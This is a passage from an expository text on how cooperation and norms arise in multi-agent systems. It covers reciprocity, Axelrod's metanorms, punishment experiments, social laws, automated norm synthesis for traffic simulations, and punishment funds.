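| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Tit-for-tat against itself | Constant defector against tit-for-tat |
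|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

Reciprocity that satisfies the rule can last once established, but it may not be able to get started. A single agent playing tit-for-tat among defectors loses 1 to each partner, so defection is stable too. When the chance of another round is 0.5, tit-for-tat spreads only if more than half the population already uses it, but when the chance is 0.9, about 6% is enough.

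Tit-for-tat also fails the full test of evolutionary stability, because it does no better than unconditional helping when there are no defectors. Both strategies then earn the same, so the share of unconditional helpers can drift upwards. If the chance of another round is 0.5, a newly arrived defector earns more than anyone else once these helpers make up more than a third of the population.

### Reputation among strangers

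Agents that never meet twice can still reward cooperation if they know how their partners have treated others. In Nowak's model of indirect reciprocity, pairs form at random, and the first agent decides whether to help the second. The first agent knows the second's reputation with probability *q*. A cooperator helps unless it knows the recipient is a defector.

In a population of cooperators, each agent gives help as often as it receives it and nets *b* − *c*. A defector receives help only from those who do not know its record, so it earns (1 − *q*)*b*. Cooperation is stable if

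`b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b`

The threshold is again one third. If agents know half of the reputations they need, cooperators earn 2 and a defector earns 1.5. If they know a fifth, the defector earns 2.4.

The single number *q* combines several conditions. Someone must have observed the recipient's past conduct and reported it truthfully, and the donor must be able to recognize the recipient as the same agent. The record must also show why an agent refused to help. If it lists only refusals, an agent that refuses to help a known defector will look like a defector itself, and others may then refuse to help it.

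*Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, a 2022 paper on large-scale cooperation, points out that the effort of tracking everyone's reputation rises steeply with group size. If every agent keeps a record on every other, 100 agents need 9,900 records and 10,000 agents need nearly 100 million. A shared rating service like ANTE's needs only one record per agent, but someone has to run it and the agents have to trust it, so it already resembles an institution.

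### Axelrod's norms and metanorms

Reciprocity works less well in groups. An agent can respond to a free-rider in a shared fund by withholding its own contribution, but this also hurts the other contributors. Suppose every agent contributes only as long as all the others have done so, and each accidentally fails to contribute in 1% of rounds. With four agents, cooperation lasts about 25 rounds on average. With 100 agents, it has a 63% chance of breaking down in the first round.

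Peer punishment can be aimed at the free-rider alone. In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated it with 20 agents, each with a "boldness" and a "vengefulness" between 0 and 1. In each round, every agent had one opportunity to defect and knew the chance, chosen at random, that any given agent would see it. An agent defected if its boldness exceeded that chance. The defector gained 3 points and each of the others lost 1. Agents that saw the defection punished it with a probability equal to their vengefulness, and each punishment took 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher. After every four rounds, the program made two copies of each of the most successful agents, dropped the least successful and made a few random changes.

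In Axelrod's simulation, if all the agents are fully vengeful, defecting lowers an agent's expected score unless the chance of being seen by any one agent is below 1 in 57. But only the punisher loses points by punishing, while everyone shares the benefit, so less vengeful agents tend to score higher. Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. A norm against defection became established in one run and collapsed in two. The other two ended with little defection but also little willingness to punish it.

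Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents could also punish anyone they saw fail to punish a defection. The punisher and the punished agent each lost as much as they would have if the punishment had been for defecting. All five new runs ended with low boldness and high vengefulness.

That success did not last when others ran the model for longer. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran it 1,000 times for a million generations each, which no computer available to Axelrod could have done. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, reported that it collapsed in nearly 70% of runs.

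The norm weakened because it had made defection rare. When boldness is very low, agents defect only when hardly anyone will see, so an agent that fails to punish a defection is unlikely to be caught either. For long stretches nobody defects at all. Vengeful and forgiving agents then earn the same, so vengefulness can drift downwards by chance, much as unconditional helpers drift into a population playing tit-for-tat. By the time a bold agent appears, too few others may be willing to punish it.

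Galan and Izquierdo also found that the outcome depended on some of Axelrod's more or less arbitrary choices. In the original model, an agent could be punished up to 342 times in one round for failing to punish, losing 3,078 in total, although defecting gained it only 3. When they divided the losses to both the punisher and the punished in this second-level punishment by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. Some equally reasonable rules for choosing which agents to copy also made collapse more likely. Raising the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 kept the norm in place in almost all runs, because agents defected more often and those that failed to punish were therefore caught more often. This works only because the model uses a single number for an agent's willingness to punish defectors and its willingness to punish non-punishers. If the two could vary separately, agents could obey the norm without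 taking the loss that comes with enforcing it.

Boyd and Richerson (1992) reached a more general result mathematically in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. If an agent gains more from a cooperative group than it loses by punishing all the others into cooperating, punishers can persist alongside agents that cooperate only when punished. Punishing may then leave the punisher better off, but Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishers cannot exceed a modest share of the population. If the penalties are large enough, a "moralistic" strategy of cooperating and punishing both defectors and those who fail to punish can also be evolutionarily stable.

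The drawback is that moralistic punishment can stabilize any costly behavior, whether or not it helps the group, hence the words "or anything else" in the title. In the first section's example of a fund that shrinks contributions instead of doubling them, an agent would save 0.8 by refusing to contribute. But if each of the other three agents fines it 0.6 for refusing, the fines total 1.8, so everyone keeps contributing at a loss.

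### Fehr and Gächter's experiments

People punish free-riders more readily than these models would suggest. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this with a public goods game for groups of four. Each player had 20 units and chose how many to put into a common project. The project multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally, so a player got back 0.4 of each unit contributed. In some rounds, players could then see what the others had contributed and pay to reduce another player's earnings. *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) describes a version in which each unit spent on punishment took three from the target and no player met the same person twice.

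In the experiments reported in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), players who could not punish one another began by contributing slightly more than half of their units, and contributions fell as the rounds went on. When they could punish, players began at close to 60%, so the threat alone had some effect. Contributions then rose, to almost 100% in groups that stayed together, and they also rose when the experimenters formed new groups after every round. The further a player fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished that player, even when punishing was costly and brought no material benefit.

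Direct reciprocity cannot explain the punishment among strangers, because the punisher would never meet the target again. Economists and biologists distinguish "weak" reciprocity, which people practise only when it profits them, from "strong" reciprocity (Guala, 2010). Fehr and Gächter's results became a leading piece of evidence for strong reciprocity.

These experiments do not show that punishment leaves a group better off. Each act of punishment in the 2002 version destroyed four units, one from the punisher and three from the target. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, note that such losses often exceed the gains from greater cooperation in experiments of this kind. The net effect tends to improve in longer games, because players rarely have to punish once everyone believes the threat.

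### Leaving punishment to others

Punishing free-riders benefits the group, so agents can also free-ride by leaving the punishment to others. In the earlier example of four agents whose fund doubles contributions, if any agent can pay 0.2 to fine another 0.6, a single fine is enough to deter a lone free-rider. But the contributor that imposes the fine ends up with 0.3, while the other two keep 0.5. Each of the three would therefore prefer that another contributor impose it.

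Agents that contribute but do not punish are second-order free-riders. Punishing lowers the punisher's earnings, so if agents copy whoever earns more, these contributors displace the punishers, and agents that do not contribute then return. Punishing the non-punishers leads to the same problem, because it also lowers the earnings of whoever does it.

Boyd and colleagues propose that agents coordinate their punishment of free-riders. In most earlier models, punishers acted alone and unconditionally, so the first few suffered large losses and died out. In this model, would-be punishers first signal their willingness and act only if enough others join them. Their total losses from punishing a free-rider also fall as more of them take part. Under these conditions, punishment can spread from a small minority and raise the group's average payoff. But Boyd and colleagues calibrated the model to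 early human groups, where several people can subdue one person more easily than one can. By contrast, several programs each paying a fixed fee to impose a fine would save nothing by acting together.

Another remedy is to let agents stay out of the game. When free-riders are common, an agent that works alone may earn more than one that takes part. Participation then falls, which gives contributors who punish a new chance to spread. In *Emergence of the Social Contract*, the mathematician Karl Sigmund reports that punishment emerges in these models only if participation is voluntary, whether players punish each other directly or pay into a punishment fund in advance. Cooperation still tends to rise and fall in cycles, and many agents may spend much of their time outside the game.

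Competition between groups can also help, if groups with punishers grow faster or if others copy them. In Nowak's simplest model of this kind, which contains no punishment, cooperation spreads if

`b/c > 1 + n/m`

where *n* is the maximum size of a group and *m* is the number of groups. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, groups of up to 20 agents would require more than ten groups. The formula assumes that payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction and that groups rarely split. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that competition between groups is unnecessary, because even modest punishment can bring in enough cooperation to repay the punisher.

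### Punished cooperators and feuds

Players can use peer punishment against anyone, not only free-riders. *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, a critique of strong reciprocity theory, warns that they may punish anyone who has more than they do. This can be a good strategy if earnings relative to others determine who gets copied, because paying 0.2 to take 0.6 from a rival gains the punisher 0.4 relative to that rival. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, an experimental study from 2017, found that people also use punishment to uphold norms that harm the group.

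*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) includes the punishment of cooperators, which many models leave out because it seems pointless. In its simulations, players could pay in advance for the punishment of either defectors or cooperators, or stay out of the game. When players could not see which kind of punishment was in place, allowing the punishment of cooperators reduced cooperation by about 6%. Few players used it, but it gave defectors another way to take over.

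In this model, the remedy is to let players know before they act whether free-riders will be punished. The population then settles into a stable mixture in which a minority gives up some of its payoff to support punishment and the rest contribute only when that punishment is in place. With groups of five and García and Traulsen's standard settings, their formula gives about 23% supporters, so 73% of groups have the punishment. In groups of ten, 69% still have it. These results assume that a single supporter can set up the punishment for the whole group and that everyone can tell reliably whether it exists.

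Punished agents may also take revenge. In the four-agent game, two agents that fine each other once a round each lose 0.8 per round, most of the 1 that they earn from full cooperation. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment with strangers, no two players met twice, so no feud could develop. The rise in contributions there therefore does not show how well punishment works when the target can retaliate later.

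Announcing the norm may reduce the need for fines. *Punish and Voice*, a 2013 study that combined a laboratory experiment with simulations, found that telling people what the norm was raised cooperation and that material punishment then maintained it. Punishment could therefore be rarer and milder, which leaves fewer occasions for revenge but would not end a feud that has already begun. Coordinated punishment may help more, since a target cannot easily retaliate against a whole group.

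### Mistakes that set off retaliation

Tit-for-tat has its own weakness. If two agents are helping each other and one defects by accident, its partner defects in the next round, the first agent then retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each now averages 1 a round instead of 2, until another accident occurs or the game ends.

Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections. In a long game, it can forgive each one with probability up to 1 − *c/b*, which is two thirds here. At that rate, a constant defector receives help in two thirds of rounds and averages 2, the same as a cooperator, so forgiving more often would make defection profitable. Retaliation also dies out quickly at that rate, with a 1 in 243 chance that a single mistake sets off five retaliations in a row.

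An agent using another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if it did well and changes it otherwise. After an accidental defection, the defector has done well and defects again, while its partner has done badly and switches to defection. Both earn 0 in that round, so both switch back to helping in the next. Against a constant defector, however, the strategy keeps returning to cooperation and loses 1 every other round. Nowak concludes that tit-for-tat is better at starting cooperation among defectors, while win-stay, lose-shift is better at maintaining it.

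Both remedies apply to pairs of agents. In a large group, one agent's mistake can still lead everyone to stop contributing, which is a reason to punish individual defectors instead.

### Too many stable outcomes

Repeated play can support cooperation, but it can also support many other outcomes. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by being the only one to change its strategy. The folk theorem states that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if every agent gets more than the worst payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. Powers and colleagues explain that this requires agents to care enough about future payoffs, not know when the game will end, and have enough information about what the others did.

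In the four-agent game, the worst the others can do to an agent is contribute nothing, which leaves it with 0 if it keeps its own unit. Full cooperation, which gives each agent 1, is therefore an equilibrium. So is everyone contributing in one round out of ten, which gives each an average of 0.1. In a third equilibrium, three agents contribute in every round and get 0.5 each, while the fourth never contributes and gets 1.5. If any refusal by the three leads all of them to stop contributing for good, a contributor that keeps its unit gains 0.5 once and then loses 0.5 in every later round. It therefore does better to keep contributing as long as the chance of another round is above one half.

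Copying does not reliably select the best of these outcomes. Agents in a study by Vinitsky and colleagues, for instance, sometimes settled on planting berries that none of them preferred. An agent that tries alone to move the group to a better outcome usually ends up worse off.

The usual remedy is to create shared expectations about what others will do, which Powers and colleagues see as one of the functions of institutions. Institutional rules can also create the conditions the folk theorem requires, for example by organizing monitoring and spreading information about reputations. But someone has to maintain the rules, and agents can coordinate as firmly on a bad rule as on a good one.

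### Which assumptions fit software agents

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population in which any agent is equally likely to meet any other. A very large open system comes close to this, but reciprocity is harder to sustain in such a population. If 10,000 agents meet at random, the chance that an agent's next partner is the same as its last is about 1 in 10,000, far below the threshold of one third. Reputation can replace reciprocity only if the information available about agents grows with their number.

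Cooperators can also survive by interacting with a few fixed neighbors. Nowak gives the condition as *b/c* > *k*, where *b* is the benefit of cooperation, *c* is its cost, and *k* is the average number of neighbors. If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, agents would need fewer than three neighbors on average, which few online markets could arrange.

The assumption that agents can copy each other's strategies is more doubtful. A program is easy to duplicate only for someone who has its code. Mahmoud and colleagues object that Axelrod's model requires access to other agents' private strategies, and that these are not available in an online network or electronic market. An observer can see only actions, which may not reveal the strategy. For example, tit-for-tat and unconditional helping look identical until someone defects. Axelrod's model also requires a central process to remove and replace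 unsuccessful agents, which is odd in a system that is supposed to have no central authority.

Mahmoud and colleagues also reject the assumption that agents know about every violation and every failure to punish. In their revised model, agents learn from their own results instead of copying others, and they must see a defection themselves before they can punish another agent for letting it go unpunished. This is more realistic for software, but agents have fewer chances to enforce the metanorm.

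Both reciprocity rules assume that an agent keeps its identity. If a defector keeps changing its name, the chance of meeting again and *q* are both effectively zero, so it earns 3 from every partner that helps strangers. Refusing to help newcomers would stop this, but would also shut out honest ones.

Fehr and Gächter found that people were willing to punish others at a loss to themselves, but a designer cannot expect this of software. Vinitsky and colleagues had to build a motive to punish into their agents. In an open system, an owner who removed that motive from an agent would avoid the losses from punishing and still benefit when other agents punished.

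## Choosing which rules to impose

Agents that work out their own conventions can settle on bad ones, but an institution can also enforce a bad rule effectively, so its designer must still decide which rules to impose. Computer scientists first tried to compute good rules before a system starts. Later they built software that writes rules in response to conflicts, and then software that makes candidate rules compete for adoption by agents.

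### What makes a social law useful

Shoham and Tennenholtz define a social law as a set of constraints, each forbidding an action under certain conditions. The designer lists the states that agents may need to reach, called focal states. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan for reaching any other focal state, and that plan works whatever the other agents lawfully do.

Suppose robots travel both ways along a corridor between a charging point and a loading bay. The two ends are the focal states. Without a law, no plan is certain to work, because another robot may approach on the same side. A law against all movement would prevent collisions, but it isn't useful because no robot could get from one end to the other. A keep-right law is useful, provided it also forbids stopping in the corridor.

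A stricter law lets an agent better predict the results of its actions but leaves it fewer actions to choose from. Shoham and Tennenholtz's more elaborate traffic law is meant to balance the two. It divides the grid into blocks separated by one-way streets. Robots choose their own routes along the streets, and whichever robot reaches a junction first goes first. Inside a block, the law is stricter about where robots enter, wait and leave. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a trip the length of one side of the grid takes about three times as long as it would for a robot on its own.

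### Why a useful law is hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is, in general, NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Finding one is hard because the effect of an action can depend on which other actions the law forbids. In their proof, an agent must pass through a chain of states, with a few possible actions at each step. Actions come in opposed pairs, like driving on the left and driving on the right, and each works only if the law forbids its opposite. A prohibition that lets the agent through one step may therefore block it at another. With 30 such pairs, there are more than a billion ways to forbid one action from each.

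A slow search may be acceptable, since the designer has to do it only once. The problem is also manageable if the agents are simple enough. One example is a robot made up of separate components, such as its position and its arm, where each component has few states and only a few laws affect any change in it. Another is a system with few options in each state, a fixed number of focal states, and short, predictable plans. If the plans can be long or unpredictable, or the number of focal states can grow, the problem is NP-complete again.

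These results assume that agents obey. The search is harder if the rules must also suit self-interested agents. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) assigns a cost to each restriction and looks for the lowest-cost restrictions that give the agents an equilibrium with the desired behavior. It shows that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow as an exponential of an exponential. If the number of steps were 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a problem of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and one of size 6 about 18 quintillion.

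### Forbidding no more than necessary

Many laws may be useful for the same system. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) gives the example of robots that move between stations arranged in a ring. If every robot must move clockwise, no two collide and each can reach every station. But the rule can force long detours, as can the single route through every square of the grid.

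They call a useful law minimal if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. A minimal law leaves agents more room to adapt if their goals or surroundings change, and it may be easier to enforce because it restricts them less. They also consider whether a law is simple, meaning that agents need few capabilities to follow it. The clockwise rule is very simple, since a robot can obey it without any sensors, but it leaves the robot no choice.

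Neither criterion always identifies a single best law. At a crossroads, "give way to the right" and "give way to the left" can both be minimal, because dropping whichever one is in force would lead to collisions. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also prove that loosening a law while keeping it useful is NP-hard, so a designer who starts with an overly strict law has no easy way to loosen it.

### Writing norms in response to conflicts

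A designer of an open system may not know in advance which situations will cause conflicts. Morales (2015), in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, describes software that monitors the agents and writes norms as conflicts occur. The software doesn't need access to the agents' programs or their help. The designer only has to specify how to recognize a conflict, what each agent can perceive, and which action it took.

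One of these programs is called IRON. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2018), in *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems*, explain how it responds when two cars collide at a junction:

1. IRON goes back to the moment just before the collision and picks one of the two cars at random.
2. It records what that car could perceive, such as a car coming from its left, and what it did, which was to go forward.
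3. It creates a norm that prohibits going forward in that situation, and sends the norm to every car.
4. It observes how well the norm works, and discards it if it does not prove useful.

The new norm may cause another conflict. If a car now stops for traffic from its left, the car behind may run into it, and IRON will then create a norm to keep a safe distance. Each norm works reliably only if the other is in place. IRON does not represent this dependence, but it affects the norms' scores, because the give-way norm scores badly as long as cars that obey it are hit from behind.

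IRON treats the action just before a conflict as its cause, which is reasonable for collisions but less so for markets. If a buyer bids for more fish than it can afford and defaults an hour later, a program that checks only the previous step will miss the bid.

The software scores norms on effectiveness and necessity. In *Evolutionary Synthesis of Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues call a norm effective if the cars that obey it avoid collisions, and necessary if cars that break it collide. Suppose cars must give way both to the left and to the right. If all cars obey, none collide, so both norms are effective, but two cars that meet will both stop. If one of them breaks its norm and goes, it passes safely because the other has stopped, which shows that one of the norms is unnecessary.

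The software can measure necessity only if agents sometimes break norms, so this test does not work in a fully regimented system.

IRON also merges norms. If it has separate norms for stopping for a car from the left when the road ahead is empty, blocked or occupied, it can replace them with a single norm for stopping whenever a car comes from the left. IRON merges norms cautiously, while a later program, SIMON, generalizes on less evidence and revises the result if it proves too broad. *Online Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2015) describes the goal as a set of concise norms that coordinate the agents without overregulating them.

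A shorter list of norms can be more restrictive than a longer one. "Give way to any approaching car" is a single norm, but when two cars meet, it makes both stop. LION, another program in the series, is therefore also designed to preserve as much of the agents' freedom as possible.

In *Evolutionary Synthesis of Stable Normative Systems*, Morales and colleagues tested effectiveness and necessity as criteria in 500 traffic simulations, in which norms that scored well spread to more cars. Cars had a 10% chance of breaking each applicable norm. Every simulation ended with norms that were both effective and necessary. In 67% of simulations, the cars adopted the same set of norms for giving way to the right, and in 18%, a matching set for giving way to the left. The rest ended with slightly smaller versions of one of these sets.

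These results depend on a definition of conflict that nobody would dispute. Morales also applied the approach to an online community, where the software creates a norm once enough users complain about a kind of content. An organized group could get a norm against harmless posts by complaining about them. Conversely, buyers in a fish auction could collude without causing visible conflict, so the software would not create a norm against it.

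### Institutions that adjust their own settings

An institution can also keep its rules and change only the numbers in them, such as deadlines, inspection rates or fines. The contract framework ANTE, for example, changes the fines. Morales lists earlier systems by Bou and colleagues and by Campos and colleagues in which an authority outside the agents changes norms at run time, but notes that these systems are limited to combinations of norms available at the start.

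This limit lets participants know the range of rules they may face and lets the designer check that range in advance. But sometimes no setting works, as with ANTE's cautious and selfish agents, and the institution then has no other rule to try.

The result also depends on the institution's goal. Suppose it can adjust both the fine and the rate of monitoring in the four-agent game, and its goal is to record as few violations as possible. It can reach zero either by checking every agent and fining free-riders 0.6, or by switching off the monitor, after which nobody contributes. If the goal is instead to maximize the agents' total payoff, the two options are no longer equally good, because the first yields 4 a round, before the cost of monitoring, and the second yields 0.

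### Norms that compete for followers

IRON stops searching once it finds a set of norms that works well enough, even if agents would gain by switching to a different set. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by simulating the system and making norms compete. A norm spreads when its followers do better than average, as in the replicator equation, and the designer adopts the set that wins.

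Their main example is a junction where two cars meet, one on the left and one on the right. Each can go or stop. The first number in each cell is the left car's reward.

| | Right car goes | Right car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Left car goes** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.7 |
| **Left car stops** | 0.7, 1 | 0.7, 0.7 |

Suppose half the cars follow no rule and always go, while the other half give way to the right. A car on the right goes in either case, so the outcome depends only on the left car. Each car is equally likely to be on either side and to meet either kind of driver, which gives four equally likely cases:

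| Case | Reward with no rule | Reward for giving way to the right |
|---|---|---|
| On the left, meets a car with no rule | 0 | 0.7 |
| On the left, meets a car that gives way | 0 | 0.7 |
| On the right, meets a car with no rule | 0 | 0 |
| On the right, meets a car that gives way | 1 | 1 |
| **Average (fitness)** | **0.25** | **0.6** |

The average for the whole population is 0.425. The software then updates the share of cars that give way:

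`new share = old share + old share × (fitness − average)`

`0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.425) = 0.5875`

After one step, 58.75% of the cars give way to the right, up from 50%. The 2018 journal article uses a different formula, which multiplies the old share by the norm's fitness divided by the average fitness and would raise the share to about 71%. The choice of formula affects how quickly the norm spreads, but under both formulas giving way spreads at the expense of having no rule.

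### What the cars settled on

Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a crossroads on a 7-by-7 grid, with all four norms available. Cars began without norms, and the software created candidate norms for each new kind of conflict. The norms took an average of 54 rounds to settle. When two cars met at a clear junction, giving way to the right was the outcome 49% of the time, and giving way to the left 51%. Neither rule is better here, so which one spreads depends on chance. When a crash blocked the road ahead of both cars, they always learned to stop.

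The 2017 paper gives conflicting results for "prevention games", in which a car follows another that might stop suddenly. According to the text, 90% of these games ended with a norm to stop and keep a safe distance, and 10% with a norm to go. A table reverses these figures. The table is probably wrong, because a later test in the paper matches the text. In the journal article's main experiment, 100% of these games ended with the norm to stop, but in a later test with the same rewards only about 91% did.

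The journal article also shows that norms for different situations can depend on each other. In one experiment, cars were impatient before they reached the junction and would not keep a safe distance, so a car that stopped at the junction was likely to be hit from behind. The norm that spread there was for one of the two cars to accelerate and cross first. If the designer had solved the junction separately, they would have arrived at a norm to give way, and cars that obeyed it would have been hit from behind.

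To test stability, Morales and colleagues started 100 simulations with every car following one of the winning sets. In each of 400 rounds, they replaced a tenth of the norms in a tenth of the cars with random ones. The cars always returned to the original set. They explain that a car does best to give way to the right as long as most others do, so about half the cars would have to switch before the opposite norm took over.

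The test may be weaker than it looks. The fitness formula in both papers multiplies a norm's reward by the share of cars that already follow it, as well as by the shares of the norms those cars meet. This doesn't affect the comparison when two norms have 50% each, as in the example, but it gives any rare norm a low fitness. Suppose that stopping behind another car earns 0.7, that going earns 0.9 on average, and that only 1% of cars go. The formula gives going a fitness of 0.009 and stopping a fitness of 0.693, so the better norm dies out. If the software used the formula as printed, almost any norm would pass the test once nearly every car followed it.

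### Drivers who do not mind colliding

Which norms are stable depends on what the drivers want. In the journal article, Morales and colleagues varied the reward for stopping from 0 to 1, while a collision always earned 0 and going safely earned 1. A higher reward for stopping represents drivers who care more about avoiding collisions than about delay.

| Reward for stopping | Average rounds to settle | Collisions avoided |
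|---|---|---|
| 0 | 278 | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 185 to 269 | Up to 82% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | About 54 | Up to 93% |
| 1 | 237 | 100% |

When stopping earns nothing, a collision is no worse for a driver than waiting, and the stable norms let everyone go. Both cars at a junction learn to stop, and stay there forever, if stopping earns as much as going. Every driver then avoids collisions and gets the highest possible reward without ever arriving, because the reward function counts waiting safely as a complete success.

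The 500 simulations described earlier also rewarded stopping and going equally, yet traffic did not come to a halt. This is probably because those simulations also scored norms on necessity, so a norm that made both cars stop would have scored badly.

These results make the method useful for predicting which rules a population will accept. But the designer must know the agents' preferences in advance, and those preferences must not change. Neither condition is likely to hold in an open system, where a new agent's owner may want something that no earlier participant did. Morales and colleagues suggest that individual agents could run the method themselves and update their norms as conditions change, but they have not tested this.

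### Why a stable norm may not be a good one

Once everyone gives way to the right, each driver at the junction does best by complying. A car on the left that refuses to stop gets 0 instead of 0.7, and a car on the right that stops anyway gets 0.7 instead of 1. So nobody has to monitor or fine the drivers, except perhaps to deal with mistakes.

In a social dilemma, the same process selects against the useful norm. Suppose half the agents in the four-agent game follow a norm to contribute and the rest follow no rule. On average, an agent has 1.5 contributors among the other three, so it nets 0.25 if it contributes and 0.75 if it keeps its unit. Under the 2017 update formula, with ordinary average payoffs as fitness, the share of contributors falls from 50% to 37.5% in one step and keeps falling. With a fine of 0.6 and certain detection, an agent that keeps its unit nets 0.15, and the share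 of contributors rises to 52.5%.

Morales and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot produce norms for a goal the agents do not share, such as preventing collisions when drivers do not mind colliding, and they planned to add sanctions. The traffic results therefore show that norms can sustain themselves when agents already want to coordinate, but they are not evidence that evolution will find norms that solve social dilemmas.

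Even in a coordination game, a stable norm may be the worse one. Suppose the road from the left is uphill, so a car there earns only 0.4 if it has to stop. The average reward is 0.7 if cars give way to the right and 0.85 if they give way to the left. Giving way to the right is still stable, because a car on the left that refuses to stop collides and gets 0. More than 35% of the drivers would have to switch together for switching to increase their rewards. A designer who can change the rule for everyone at once could easily make this improvement. That is a good reason to have an institution even when nobody wants to break the rules.

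The designer still needs some standard for deciding which norm is better. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) choose norms according to the moral values they promote. Their method takes a list of candidate norms, an estimate of how far each one promotes each value, and society's partial ranking of the values, which someone has to supply. It then finds the best norms by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that existing software can handle. For the uphill road, a society that puts total travel time first would choose the norm of giving way to the left, while one that puts pedestrian safety first might make both cars stop.

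## Who pays for enforcement, and who makes the rules

The earlier examples mostly assumed that someone would pay for monitoring and that a designer would choose the rules. If no one owns the system, the agents may have to do both themselves, just as farmers who share an irrigation canal might hire a guard and vote on how much water each may take.

### A fund for punishment

Peer punishment depends on agents that are willing to give up some of their own payoff to punish a violation they have seen, and agents that leave the punishing to others end up better off. Under pool punishment, members pay in advance for a body that punishes violators, much as taxpayers fund a police force. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares the two in a mathematical model.

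In one simulation, up to five agents play together. Each can contribute 1 unit, which the game triples and divides among the other players, so a contributor gets nothing back from its own unit. Members of the punishment fund also pay 0.7 before the game starts, and the fund then takes 0.7 from each free-rider for every fund member in the group. Peer punishers act after the game, when each pays 0.7 to take 0.7 from a free-rider. An agent that stays out of the game earns 1.

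Pool punishment is less efficient than peer punishment because members pay for the fund whether or not anyone breaks the rules. If all the players are members of the fund, each nets only 1.3, compared with 2 if all are peer punishers, because then there is nobody to punish.

A punishment fund exposes second-order free-riders, which contribute to the game but not to punishment. When everyone contributes to the game, nobody can tell a peer punisher from a contributor that would never punish anyone. Members of a fund pay before the game, so everyone can see who has not paid, and the fund can punish those agents too. In a group of four, an agent that contributes to the game but not to the fund saves 0.7 and loses 2.8.

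The table shows the long-run results for a population of 100 in which agents always copy higher earners and very rarely try something new.

| Punishment available | Are second-order free-riders punished? | Long-run population |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | No | 14% fund members; the rest split evenly between other contributors, free-riders and non-participants |
| Pool only | Yes | Almost all fund members |
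| Peer and pool | No | 95% peer punishers |
| Peer and pool | Yes | Almost all fund members |

In the last row, agents that copy higher earners settle on the arrangement with the lower payoff. The fund is stable because no single agent gains by leaving it, even though all would net 0.7 more if they could drop it together and still cooperate.

### The option to stay out

As in the models described earlier, both kinds of punishment emerge only if agents can decline to play. Suppose all five agents in a group must take part, and one joins the fund while the other four free-ride. The member pays 1.7 in total and gets nothing back. Each free-rider receives 0.75 from the member's contribution and loses 0.7 to the fund's punishment, so it nets 0.05 and has no reason to copy the member.

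If agents can stay out, they abandon a game full of free-riders because they earn 1 elsewhere. If two members of the fund then appear among these non-participants and play together, each receives 3 from the other and pays 1.7, for a net gain of 1.3. Others start to copy them because this is more than non-participants earn.

This escape requires a real alternative to the game. Nobody can opt out of the global climate, for example, and a software agent may have no alternative if its owner's customers all use one market. Sigmund and colleagues also leave open how the fund is set up and who would supervise the people running it.

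### Students choose an institution

*The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2013) tested the theory on 238 first-year students in Vienna. The students played 50 rounds in 18 separate groups of 12 to 14. In each round, they received 3 units and chose a game without punishment, a game with peer punishment or a game with a punishment fund, or stayed out and received an extra 0.5 units. Those who chose a game played it with the members of their group who had chosen the same one.

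As in the model, the other players shared three units for every unit contributed. A peer punisher paid 0.5 to take 1 from each free-rider. Members of the fund paid 0.5 in advance, and each free-rider lost 1 for every member. If everyone cooperated, players would therefore net 2 under peer punishment and 1.5 with the fund.

In nine groups, the fund punished only players who did not contribute to the game. In the other nine, it also punished those who contributed to the game but not to the fund. After each round, the students learned how many players had chosen each option and what they had earned, but not who had done what. They had 15 seconds to make their next choice.

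| | Fund punishes only free-riders in the game | Fund also punishes those who don't pay into it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Players choosing the fund in round 1 | 31% | 36% |
| Players choosing the fund in round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Decisions to contribute, over all rounds | 48.9% | 88.2% |

The two sets of groups had similar preferences at first, but these diverged as the students gained experience. When the fund did not punish second-order free-riders, students who chose the game with the fund paid into it in only 54 of 1,149 decisions. When the fund did punish them, students paid into it in 3,155 of 3,174 decisions.

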